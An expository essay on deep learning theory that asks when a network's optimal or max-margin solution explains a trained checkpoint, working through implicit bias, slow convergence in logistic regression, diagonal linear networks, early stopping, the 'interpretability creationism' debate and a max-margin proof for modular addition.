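# When the optimal solution does and does not explain a trained network: endpoints, training trajectories and transient mechanisms

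## What an optimal solution can and cannot say about a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network usually works, but people rarely know how, so researchers look for explanations. Some trace the computation inside the trained network. Others work out mathematically which parameters would be best for the task, describe the computation those parameters carry out, and offer this as an account of what the trained network does. This second approach has had successes, mostly on small problems, but it depends on the easily missed assumption that training reached the best solution, or came close to it, before it was stopped.

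In modular addition, the assumption fails early in a training run and holds later in the same run. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 makes 7. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, for one simple kind of network, the solution with the widest margin between right and wrong answers consists entirely of waves, with one frequency per neuron. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a somewhat different network, a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that the trained network also added with waves, turning each number into a rotation about a circle and combining the rotations. But for roughly the first 1,400 epochs, or passes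 through the training data, the network memorised the sums in its training set, did badly on the rest, and did not use the frequencies on which the finished network depends.

Someone given the proof and the network from epoch 1,000 would have confidently described an algorithm that the network was not running. Strictly, the proof does not cover the transformer, but the mismatch at epoch 1,000 would exist even if it did.

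### Optimum, limit of training, stopping point

The word "endpoint" can mean three different things here, and a toy model is enough to pull them apart. Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, the loss. Gradient descent works out in which direction a small change of the parameters lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats:

$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta(t)),$$

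where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Now take a model with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a single training example. The model outputs $w_1 + w_2$ and ought to output 2. With the squared error as its loss, $L = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$.

The *optimum* is whatever minimises the loss, which here is any pair of numbers that sum to 2, such as (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5) or (−40, 42). It is a mathematical object that a training run need not reach. The *limit of training* is the point a particular procedure would approach if it ran for ever. Gradient descent always changes both of these parameters by the same amount, so from (0, 0) it tends to (1, 1), and from (1, 0) it tends to (1.5, 0.5). The *stopping point* is where the run ended. With a learning rate of 0.05, five steps from (0, 0) lead to about (0.67, 0.67),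 where the model outputs 1.34. Only the stopping point exists as a saved file, or checkpoint, that anyone can study or deploy. An endpoint analysis explains this file by describing the optimum or the limit of training.

Weight decay is a penalty that steadily shrinks the parameters during training. Adding $0.001\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss of the toy model reduces the optimum from a line to a single point very close to (1, 1), the smallest pair that sums to 2. If training starts again from (1, 0), the model is close to (1.5, 0.5) after twenty steps, with almost no error left. It then moves slowly along the line of perfect fits towards (1, 1), taking about 7,000 steps to cover half the distance. At step 100, the model fits the data and shows no visible sign of still learning, but it is not at the optimum. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues,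 2026) gives the general form of this behaviour. With infinitesimal weight decay and unlimited time, training first reduces the loss as far as possible, and only then shrinks the parameters while the loss stays constant.

Classification needs one more notion, the margin. A classifier gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. If the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 3, the gap on that example is 2, and the margin is the smallest such gap over all the training examples. One can often widen every gap just by multiplying the parameters, without changing a single answer, so a fair comparison holds their size fixed. Morwani and colleagues accordingly define the normalised margin of parameters $\theta$ as

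$$\min_{(x,y)} \Big( f(\hat\theta, x)[y] - \max_{y' \neq y} f(\hat\theta, x)[y'] \Big), \qquad \hat\theta = \theta / \|\theta\|,$$

where $f(\theta, x)[y]$ is the score of answer $y$ on input $x$. The max-margin solution makes this number as large as possible. Margin and weight decay are closely related. Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem by Colin Wei and others (2019), for networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it. As one turns the penalty on parameter size down towards zero, the margin of the best penalised solution approaches the largest margin there is. This is a theorem about optima. Whether gradient descent finds them is another matter.

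Even without a penalty, a training procedure can favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This is its implicit bias. In the toy model, for example, gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to the smallest of infinitely many perfect fits. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses a linear classifier whose training examples a flat boundary can separate without error. Larger parameters always lower its loss further, so no finite parameters minimise it. During training, the parameters grow without limit while their direction converges to the max-margin one, even though the margin is not part of the objective. A training run stops at finite parameters, which are therefore not an optimum.

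### From the optimum to a checkpoint

To get from "this is the best solution" to "this is what the checkpoint computes, and that is why", one needs four steps.

1. Somebody has characterised the optimum, and it is essentially unique, which is to say that all the optimal solutions share the mechanism in question.
2. This training procedure, with its particular optimiser, starting point and penalties, heads for that optimum.
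3. It gets close within a time that one can state.
4. The run lasted that long, and the solution then stayed in place until the stopping point.

Each condition can fail even when the ones before it hold. Uniqueness fails in the toy model without weight decay, where knowing that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ determines the model's output on its one example but not how much each parameter contributes. Uniqueness also depends on how finely we describe the mechanism, the internal computation by which a network produces an output, which is why the condition includes the word "essentially". *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Curt Tigges and others (2024) that followed circuits in language models across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, while the particular neurons involved changed a good deal. An optimum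 may well determine the algorithm but not which neuron does what, and for most purposes that is unique enough.

A unique optimum does not explain a trained network if training leads to a different solution. Soudry and colleagues stress that the bias towards the max-margin direction is a property of gradient descent. Switching to Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, changes the implicit bias even if the data and the loss stay the same. An argument from the task and the loss therefore also needs to take the optimiser into account.

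The linear classifier tends to the max-margin direction, but so slowly that no ordinary run reaches it. Even when the time needed to converge is finite and known, a run may end sooner, because people stop runs for reasons unrelated to convergence, such as the computing budget. The last clause of the fourth step is needed because a run can appear to have reached its limit when it hasn't. In the toy model, the loss is flat at (1.5, 0.5), but weight decay is still moving the weights. A mechanism that matches an account of the ideal solution can also be temporary, as when a network that had learned to answer from examples in its input later stops doing so.

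Researchers can find out what a checkpoint computes without the four steps, by examining it directly. Nanda and colleagues did this without any theorem about optima, and they found good evidence that the finished transformer adds by rotation. Removing any of its five key frequencies made the loss markedly worse, while removing the other frequencies did not. The four steps are still needed to claim that the network computes this *because* it is optimal, or to predict anything about a network that nobody has examined.

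### What can happen on the way

The trajectory is the sequence of parameter values from the start of training to the stopping point. A few patterns in trajectories are common enough to have names.

How much a network's internal structure changes during training can depend on a scaling factor. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons, with the learner's output multiplied by a constant. When the constant is 0.1, the weights grow a great deal and gather around the teacher's three directions. When it is 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move, because a tiny change in them has a large effect on the output. Researchers call the second case the kernel (or "lazy") regime, in which the network behaves like a linear model on features fixed at the start. In the first case, the rich regime,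 the features themselves change. The two runs use the same architecture and task but produce very different internal structure.

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the transformer soon got every training sum right but took around 10,000 epochs to get nearly all the unseen sums right. Their networks did not grok on this task without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

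In work on language models, in-context learning (ICL) means solving a task from examples in the input, with no change to the parameters. A model that continues "hot, cold; tall, short; wet," with "dry" has inferred from two examples that the task is to give opposites. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations that training stored in the parameters, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with no examples in the input. The two can be hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone, since either may produce the right one.

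Induction heads are one mechanism behind in-context learning. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another, and an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Marlowe" and "Captain" appears again, the head raises the score of "Marlowe" as the next word. Biderman and colleagues treat induction heads as the success story of research on training. Catherine Olsson and others (2022) found that these heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improves. Later work complicated the link. For example, it found that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise the task in their weights.

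A transient mechanism forms, drives behaviour for a time and then fades or gives way to another. Training is path dependent when the solution at a given time depends on the starting values, the order of the data or earlier phases of training, and not only on the objective. The toy model without weight decay is a simple example, because training from (0, 0) and from (1, 0) leads to permanently different solutions. With weight decay, both starting points lead to the same solution, but this is not apparent for some thousands of steps.

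### The quarrel over looking only at the end

Most interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside, examines a single checkpoint without considering how training produced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as the usual practice. Naomi Saphra criticized it as "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 article of that title in The Gradient.

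Saphra takes evolutionary biology as her model. A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick has been tricked, but for centuries Europeans thought it was a gracious host, and only the history of the cuckoo's habits reveals the trick. Without a system's history, she argues, it is "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". A structure in a finished network may be like the human tailbone, left over from an earlier stage when it did something. It may also be a side effect that never did anything, or it may have mattered only because a later structure needed it in order to form. All of this is plausible because early and late training differ enough. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of which word tends to follow which, and they show linguistic patterns only later.

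Saphra's best example concerns image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she reports that preventing these neurons from developing during training improves performance, even though their selectivity suggests that the network needs them to recognise the class. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, cite later work that identifies the neurons as a vestige of early training.

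Saphra thinks that switching off parts of a finished network is not enough to show what those parts do. A neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may interact strongly with everything around it, in which case removing it reveals little about how the model handles French. She prefers to check whether a structure and an ability arise together during training. In one kind of language model, researchers saw an internal structure develop and, immediately afterward, the model's grasp of certain difficult points of grammar improve.

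A case from Saphra's own work bears directly on the four steps. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starts, and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The runs might have been trapped in different regions of the loss, or one cluster might have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case the slow runs would have caught up with more training. The final checkpoints alone could not distinguish these explanations. Intermediate checkpoints showed that runs near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on. The version of *Interpretability Creationism* in The Gradient adds that some runs did move to the better cluster, which an earlier version on Saphra's site does not mention.

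She grants that some claims about a network need no training history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin, and researchers can likewise establish from a finished network that a given neuron responds to a given property, or that some piece of information is still accessible inside. She also grants that causal claims, including those about training, require interventions as well as observation. She asks only that researchers run the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints and see whether the explanation still holds.

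Saphra's criticism applies less to endpoint analysis than one might expect. She objects to inferring a mechanism from the network at the end of training, whereas endpoint analysis derives the mechanism from the optimal solution, which has no training history and so no vestigial features. But if real networks keep features left over from earlier in training, as her evidence suggests, a correct description of the optimum will be an incomplete description of the checkpoint, and possibly a wrong one where those features still drive the output.

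Endpoint analysis can help explain why a network learns one solution rather than another, which a record of the run cannot do alone. Every checkpoint of the modular-addition run would show when each wave appeared, but not why the network uses waves. Morwani and colleagues point out that plenty of other circuits would add numbers equally well, and they criticize studies of individual networks for typically leaving this question open. Their answer is that the wave solution has the largest margin. That explanation depends on the task, the architecture and the way parameter size is measured, not on a random seed or an epoch. Where the remaining steps hold, it therefore applies to future runs as well as past ones, whereas a trajectory primarily describes a single run.

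Saphra also uses the word "why" in the Quanta interview, where she says that most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way, meaning what happened in training to make it so. Biderman and colleagues would add that a good theory of training need not be tied to one run either, since it would apply to any model that the process produces. That is a fair description of the goal, but by their own account the field is far from having such a theory, whereas the optimum is already known for a few small problems, including the exact size of the margin.

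Neither approach is easy to apply to the largest models. Saphra notes that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. An endpoint analysis requires a theorem rather than checkpoints, but Morwani and colleagues derive theirs using the symmetry of the task, and ordinary text has little symmetry.

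## Logistic regression: a known limit that is approached very slowly

Mathematicians know the exact limit of training for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use. They also know roughly how long gradient descent takes to get close to that limit, and plain gradient descent usually takes too long to be practical.

The model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. It classifies an example as positive if the score is above zero. The direction of $w$ therefore determines every classification, and its length affects only the model's confidence. On an example with label $y = \pm 1$, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, which approaches zero but never reaches it as the score grows in the correct direction. When the score is large in that direction, the loss is nearly the same as the exponential loss, $e^{-y\,w\cdot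 x}$, which is easier to calculate with.

### Why the widest margin wins, and why so slowly

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues gives more than the direction in which the weights end up. If a flat boundary can separate the examples, then gradient descent with a small enough constant learning rate, from any starting point, has weights

$$w(t) = \hat w \,\log t + \rho(t)$$

after $t$ steps. Here $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and its direction is the max-margin direction. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. In the exceptional datasets, which have probability zero if the examples come from a continuous distribution, it grows at most like $\log\log t$.

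To see why, take the exponential loss and flip the sign of every negative example, so that all labels are positive. Each step of gradient descent then adds to $w$ a weighted sum of the training examples, in which example $x_n$ has weight $e^{-w \cdot x_n}$. An example with a score $w \cdot x_n$ of 20 has about 22,000 times less weight than one with a score of 10. As the scores grow, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still matter. In the long run, $w$ is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin solution.

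The exponential also makes the process slow. If the smallest score is $m$, the gradient is of order $e^{-m}$, so $m$ grows at a rate of about $e^{-m}$, and therefore roughly as $\log t$. The remainder generally does not shrink, but it becomes small relative to $\log t$.

Soudry and colleagues derive the convergence rates from this. For almost every dataset, the distance between the current direction and its limit falls like $1/\log t$, as does the shortfall in the margin. One minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions falls like $1/\log^2 t$. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, so they conclude that it may have to become exponentially small before the direction is close to its limit.

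Many classifiers add a constant to the score so that the boundary need not pass through the origin, and the max-margin solution then depends on whether that constant counts towards the size of the weights. When the constant is added in the usual way, by giving every example an extra feature equal to 1, gradient descent tends to the solution in which it counts. In the standard support vector machine, the textbook max-margin classifier, it does not count, so the two boundaries generally differ.

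### Two examples, worked through

A case with two training examples can be solved with pen and paper. Let the examples be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, both positive, and let the loss be the sum of their exponential losses, $L = e^{-w_1} + e^{-2w_2}$. Assume that the steps are infinitesimally small, which turns gradient descent into a smooth motion called gradient flow. Time $t$ now replaces the number of steps; with a learning rate of 0.1, time 1,000 corresponds to about 10,000 steps. The equations of motion are

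$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = e^{-w_1}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 2e^{-2w_2},$$

and starting from zero they have the solution

$$w_1 = \log(1+t), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac12 \log(1+4t).$$

The loss is therefore $1/(1+t) + 1/(1+4t)$, or about $1.25/t$. The shortest vector that gives both examples a score of at least 1 is $(1, 0.5)$, so $w_2/w_1$ approaches 0.5.

| Time $t$ | Loss | $w_2/w_1$ | Angle from the limit | Margin, as share of the maximum |
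|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.774 | 11.2° | 88.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.600 | 4.4° | 95.9% |
| $10^6$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.550 | 2.3° | 98.0% |
| $10^{12}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.525 | 1.1° | 99.0% |
| $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $10^{-30}$ | 0.510 | 0.5° | 99.6% |

For large $t$, the ratio is very nearly $0.5 + 1/\log_2 t$. Halving the gap between the ratio and 0.5 therefore requires squaring the time, from $10^3$ to $10^6$ to $10^{12}$. Consistent with the general formula, the weights approach $(1, 0.5)\log t + (0, 0.693)$. The 0.693 comes from the first moments of training and remains throughout training.

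Whether 4.4 degrees is close enough depends on the question. At time 1,000 the margin is 96 per cent of the maximum, and both training examples are on the right side. If new inputs came evenly from all directions, the trained classifier would disagree with the max-margin classifier on about one in forty. But the max-margin classifier gives the input $(1, -1.95)$ a positive score, while the trained one gives it a negative score until about time $3 \times 10^{23}$, which is longer than any run could last. An endpoint analysis would therefore describe nearly all of this classifier's behaviour correctly, except on some inputs near the boundary.

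### When the starting scale decides how long to wait

In this example the starting point makes no difference to the limit and not much to the wait. A slightly deeper model is less forgiving. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied diagonal linear networks, in which each weight of a linear classifier comes from a pair of trained parameters raised to a power:

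$$w_i = u_{+,i}^D - u_{-,i}^D .$$

The power $D$ is the depth of the network. All the parameters start at the same value $\alpha$, so the classifier starts at $w = 0$ for any $\alpha$. The network can represent the same functions as logistic regression, but training takes a different path through them.

In the kernel regime, where the features stay fixed, such a network tends to the same solution as logistic regression, the one with the largest margin for a given $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary length) of the weights. In the rich regime, a network of depth 2 tends to the solution with the largest margin for a given $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute weights), which often uses only a few of the features.

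Two earlier results seemed to disagree about which regime a classifier would be in. One had shown that training for ever leads to the rich solution from any finite $\alpha$. The other had shown that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps a network in the kernel regime. Moroshko and colleagues point out that both are true, because it matters which quantity goes to infinity first. If $\alpha$ is fixed and training never stops, the solution is the rich one. If training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$, then a large enough $\alpha$ leaves the network in the kernel regime. The boundary lies where the loss $\epsilon$ satisfies

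$$\log(1/\epsilon) \approx \text{constant} \times \alpha^D .$$

A single training example is enough to show how steep this requirement is. Let the example be $(1, 2)$, labelled positive, and the depth be 2. The kernel solution uses the two features in the proportion 1 to 2, so $w_1/w_2 = 0.5$. The rich solution ignores the first feature altogether. Solving the equations of gradient flow gives

$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh a, \qquad w_2 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh 2a,$$

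where $a$ rises from zero during training. The ratio is $1/(2\cosh a)$, which starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero, and $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is $w_1 + 2w_2$. The results for three starting scales are as follows.

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | $w_1/w_2$ when the loss is $10^{-10}$ | Loss at which $w_1/w_2$ falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1 | 0.29 | about $10^{-354}$ |
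| 10 | 0.50 | about $10^{-35{,}400}$ |

All three networks have the same limit, but at a loss of $10^{-10}$ one has nearly reached it, one is partway there, and one has hardly left the kernel solution. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a number as small as $10^{-354}$.

Moroshko and colleagues found similar figures in simulations with three training examples and three features. With $\alpha = 100$, the loss had to fall to about $10^{-8700}$ to leave the kernel regime and about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$ to get close to the limit. With $\alpha = 1$, a reasonable choice, getting close still required a loss of about $10^{-434}$. The loss doesn't have to be as small if the network is deeper or $\alpha$ is smaller. But a small $\alpha$ starts the parameters near zero, where the gradient vanishes, and they can take a very long time to move away.

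A partial theory covers the range between the two extremes. If the ratio of $\alpha^D$ to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ stays fixed while the initialization scale $\alpha$ grows, the classifier approaches a max-margin solution for a measure of size between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$. The proof requires that examples that are not support vectors of that solution also stay off the margin during the preceding stretch of training. In one simulated dataset, the support vectors changed during training and the trajectory left the predicted path. In another, several solutions tied for the largest $\ell_1$ margin and $\alpha$ determined which of them training approached, so the limit is independent of $\alpha$ only when that solution is unique.

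In regression, where the network has to output a particular number, the starting scale changes the limit itself. Blake Woodworth and others (2020) analysed the same networks with the squared loss, which training can reduce to zero at finite weights. Training then converges to the perfect fit that minimises a measure of size set by $\alpha$, which is close to $\ell_1$ for small $\alpha$ and to $\ell_2$ for large $\alpha$. Suppose the single example above has a target output of 1. The network follows the same curve as before but stops when the output reaches 1, at a ratio of 0.498 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.1$, and more training does not change the ratio. An endpoint analysis of the regression network therefore has to include $\alpha$. An analysis of the classifier can leave $\alpha$ out and still describe the limit correctly, but that description may not fit any network that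 anyone has trained.

### Better optimisers

The slow convergence may be due to plain gradient descent, whose steps become tiny because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Dividing the gradient by the loss could counteract this.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved a much faster rate for this normalised gradient descent. It also showed that switching to another loss in a broad family would not improve on the $1/\log t$ rate of the exponential and logistic losses, given a fixed step size and some technical conditions. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) improved the normalised rate by using larger steps. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky, 2021) improved it again by adding a form of momentum, in which each step also depends on earlier gradients.

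| Method | Shortfall in the margin after $t$ steps | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant step | $1/\log t$ | Soudry and colleagues |
| Normalised, shrinking steps | $\log t/\sqrt{t}$ | Nacson and colleagues |
| Normalised, constant steps | $1/t$ | Ji and Telgarsky |
| Normalised, with momentum | $1/t^2$, up to a logarithm | Ji and colleagues |

In the example with two points, normalised gradient flow follows the same curve as before, but at a different speed. It reaches the point that previously took time $t$ at time $\log(1+t) + \tfrac14\log(1+4t)$, so the ratio reaches 0.51 at time 87 instead of $10^{30}$. The slowness therefore depends on the optimiser, and somebody who trains a linear classifier this way can reasonably treat it as having reached its limit. However, because the curve is the same, the loss when the ratio reaches 0.51 is still $10^{-30}$. Normalised gradient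 flow reaches tiny losses much sooner, but a run that stops at an ordinary loss, such as 0.001, stops at the same point on the curve with either method, where the direction is not yet close to the limit.

Practical training may not resemble the fast methods. Nacson and colleagues trained an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Normalised gradient descent reached a test error of 6.93 per cent, against 9.90 for plain gradient descent. The usual method, which computes gradients on small batches and adds momentum and weight decay, reached 4.45 per cent, or 7.75 without momentum and weight decay. These results give people good reason to use weight decay, but it changes the optimum. Soudry and colleagues note that with a penalty of fixed strength, the best solution is generally not a max-margin one.

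Another way to speed up convergence is to keep the step size constant but make it very large. Classical analysis excludes such steps because beyond a certain size the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall at every step. In logistic regression, it may then oscillate for a while before it declines steadily. On separable data, small steps need roughly $1/\epsilon$ iterations to bring the loss down to $\epsilon$. Jingfeng Wu and others (2024) reduced this to roughly $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ with large steps. Gong and Li (2026) give the latest bound in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*. With a step size of $1/\epsilon$, they need only a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ iterations, though the power can be big when the margin is small and the examples span many dimensions. For two dimensions, they report a result by Crawshaw and Liu (2026) in which the number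 of steps does not depend on $\epsilon$ at all. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) obtains fast convergence without oscillation, using a schedule of gradually increasing steps that avoids the unstable phase.

But these bounds are on the loss, and a low loss reached in this way is little evidence about the direction. For the same two points, with the exponential loss and a step size of 30, the first step from zero lands on $(30, 60)$, where the loss is already below $10^{-13}$. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ is 2, far from 0.5, and the gradient is almost zero. Bringing the ratio down to 1 would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ more steps at the same step size, whereas ordinary gradient flow passes 1 at time 2, when the loss is still 0.44. Gong and Li cite a 2023 proof by Wu and others that gradient descent eventually maximises the margin for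 any constant step size, at least on non-degenerate data. The constants in that proof grow exponentially with the step size, as one would expect from this example.

### Stopping early on purpose

In noisy problems, the limit can be a bad solution. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study data with Gaussian features and random labels, where a logistic model with true weights $w^*$ gives the probability of each label. No classifier can predict such labels perfectly. But if there are at least as many features as training examples, a flat boundary can still separate the training set, including the noisy labels, and gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution as usual.

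As training continues, the weights grow without limit, so the predicted probabilities all move towards 0 or 1. Some of these near-certain predictions are wrong on new data, and the logistic loss on them keeps growing. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected loss on new data goes to infinity and that the predicted probabilities never become accurate, however much training data there is. If training instead stops at a suitable time, the expected loss approaches the best achievable value as the training set grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

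For one class of these problems, in which only a few features matter and the number of dimensions grows slightly faster than the number of examples $n$, they show that continued training worsens the predicted labels as well as making the classifier overconfident. Shrinking the final weights could correct only the overconfidence. Every classifier that fits the whole training set has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, and halving that bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power. Under fairly mild conditions, the early-stopped classifier needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. However, the stopping times in the proofs depend on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorems establish that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

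Soudry and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice: keep training even after the loss on held-out data starts to rise. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, yet the validation error improved from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. In both papers, the held-out loss rises because the weights grow. The papers differ on whether the error rate also improves, probably mainly because of label noise. The labels in CIFAR-10 are mostly correct, so fitting all of them does little harm, while in the setting of Wu and colleagues a constant fraction of the labels is essentially random. Wu and colleagues also note that their results do not contradict earlier proofs that the max-margin solution generalises well under other assumptions.

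If a run stops early, some other optimum may describe it better than the limit does. Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent after $t$ steps with the exact optimum of a penalised objective, the training loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is one divided by the product of the step size and $t$. In the example with two points, the weights at time 1,000 are $(6.91, 4.15)$, with a ratio of 0.60. The penalised optimum for $\lambda = 0.001$ is $(5.25, 3.22)$, with a ratio of 0.61. The two are much closer to each other in direction than to the limit of 0.5. For smooth convex losses in general, with small steps from a start at zero, Wu and colleagues give a much weaker guarantee that the two solutions are never more than 45 degrees apart and that their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. This is too loose to identify a mechanism, but it holds at every stopping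 time, including when the max-margin solution is still far away.

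## Modular addition: what the max-margin proof establishes

For a linear classifier, the max-margin solution is only a boundary between two classes, but in a network with hidden neurons it can also reveal a mechanism. For example, Morwani and colleagues proved that waves are the max-margin solution for modular addition. Their proof concerns only the optimum, and they used gradient descent only in experiments to check the result.

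### The task, the network and the measure of size

The network receives two integers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, where $p$ is an odd prime, and has to output $a+b \bmod p$. In the experiments $p$ is 71, so there are 5,041 possible pairs and 71 possible answers.

Each hidden neuron has three lists of $p$ weights, $u$, $v$ and $w$. It adds $u(a)$ to $v(b)$, squares the sum, and multiplies the square by $w(c)$ to get its contribution to the score of answer $c$. The total score is the sum over all neurons:

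$$f(\theta, a, b)[c] = \sum_i \big(u_i(a) + v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c).$$

The network receives each number only as a label with its own weight, and its design does not encode that 5 is next to 6. So if the weights form a smooth wave from 0 to 70, that pattern does not come from the design.

The normalised margin depends on how one measures the size of the parameters. Morwani and colleagues use the $L_{2,3}$ norm, which cubes the ordinary length of each neuron's weight vector, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root of the sum. Cubes suit this network because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its term in the sum by eight. The norm therefore doesn't favour one large neuron over several small ones that produce the same output. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, so doubling the weights would multiply the output by eight but the penalty by only four, which would favour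 a few very large neurons.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this penalty non-standard in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, and few people would choose it in practice. With the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative sums with zero instead of squaring, doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by four, so ordinary weight decay is the neutral choice.

The connection between margins and training with a penalty comes from the theorem mentioned in the introduction. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, explain it with a rough formula. Once a network fits all its examples, the penalised loss is about

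$$e^{-\gamma N^3} + \lambda N^r,$$

where $N$ is the size of the parameters, $\gamma$ the normalised margin, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $r$ a fixed power. (The exponent 3 is specific to networks like this one.) A network with a larger margin can make the first term equally small with smaller parameters, so it pays less in the second. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the best $N$ grows, even slight differences in $\gamma$ become decisive, and the margin of the best solution tends to the largest possible one. The theorem holds for any norm, depth and width, and Wei and colleagues add a version for parameters that only nearly minimise the penalised loss.

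### A certificate for the best network

Checking every possible network is out of the question, so the proof needs a shortcut. The margin is the gap on the worst pair, and worst cases are awkward to calculate with. Averages are easier. Morwani and colleagues therefore look for a network $\theta^*$ together with a probability distribution $q^*$ over the pairs, such that no network of size 1 has a larger average gap under $q^*$ than $\theta^*$ does, and $q^*$ gives weight only to pairs on which the gap of $\theta^*$ is smallest. For any other network $\theta$ of size 1,

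$$\text{margin of } \theta \;\le\; \text{average gap of } \theta \;\le\; \text{average gap of } \theta^* \;=\; \text{margin of } \theta^*,$$

with both averages taken under $q^*$. The pair $(\theta^*, q^*)$ thus certifies that $\theta^*$ is optimal.

It also restricts every other optimal network. If $\theta$ has the same margin as $\theta^*$, both inequalities must be equalities, so $\theta$ must also maximise the average gap and have the same gap on every pair with positive weight under $q^*$. One certificate therefore characterises the whole set of max-margin solutions, as the uniqueness condition in the introduction requires.

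In modular addition no pair is special, so the natural guess for $q^*$ is the uniform distribution. But the gap is measured against the *best* wrong answer, and which one is best depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues therefore replace the best wrong score with the average of all the wrong scores, which makes the gap a sum of contributions from single neurons. The new gap is never smaller than the real one, so any upper limit on it also applies to the real one, and the two are equal if all the wrong answers tie. They then need to find the best neurons and combine them so that all the wrong answers tie.

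### One neuron, one frequency

Any list of $p$ numbers is a sum of a constant and waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the list. For $p = 71$, these waves have 35 possible frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform gives the amplitude and phase of each wave.

Multiplying out the square splits a neuron's output into $u(a)^2 w(c)$, $v(b)^2 w(c)$ and $2u(a)v(b)w(c)$. The squared terms do not help on average. For a fixed $a$, the right answer runs through all $p$ possibilities as $b$ varies, so $u(a)^2 w(c)$ raises right and wrong answers equally. Only the product term is left, and Morwani and colleagues show that its average gap is

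$$\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)} \sum_j U_j V_j W_j \cos\delta_j.$$

The sum runs over the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. $U_j$, $V_j$ and $W_j$ are the transform's amplitudes for wave $j$ in $u$, $v$ and $w$, and $\delta_j$ is the wave's phase in $u$ plus its phase in $v$ minus its phase in $w$. The cosine is largest when the two input phases add up to the output phase. Changing the phases does not change the weight norm, so the best neuron's phases satisfy this condition.

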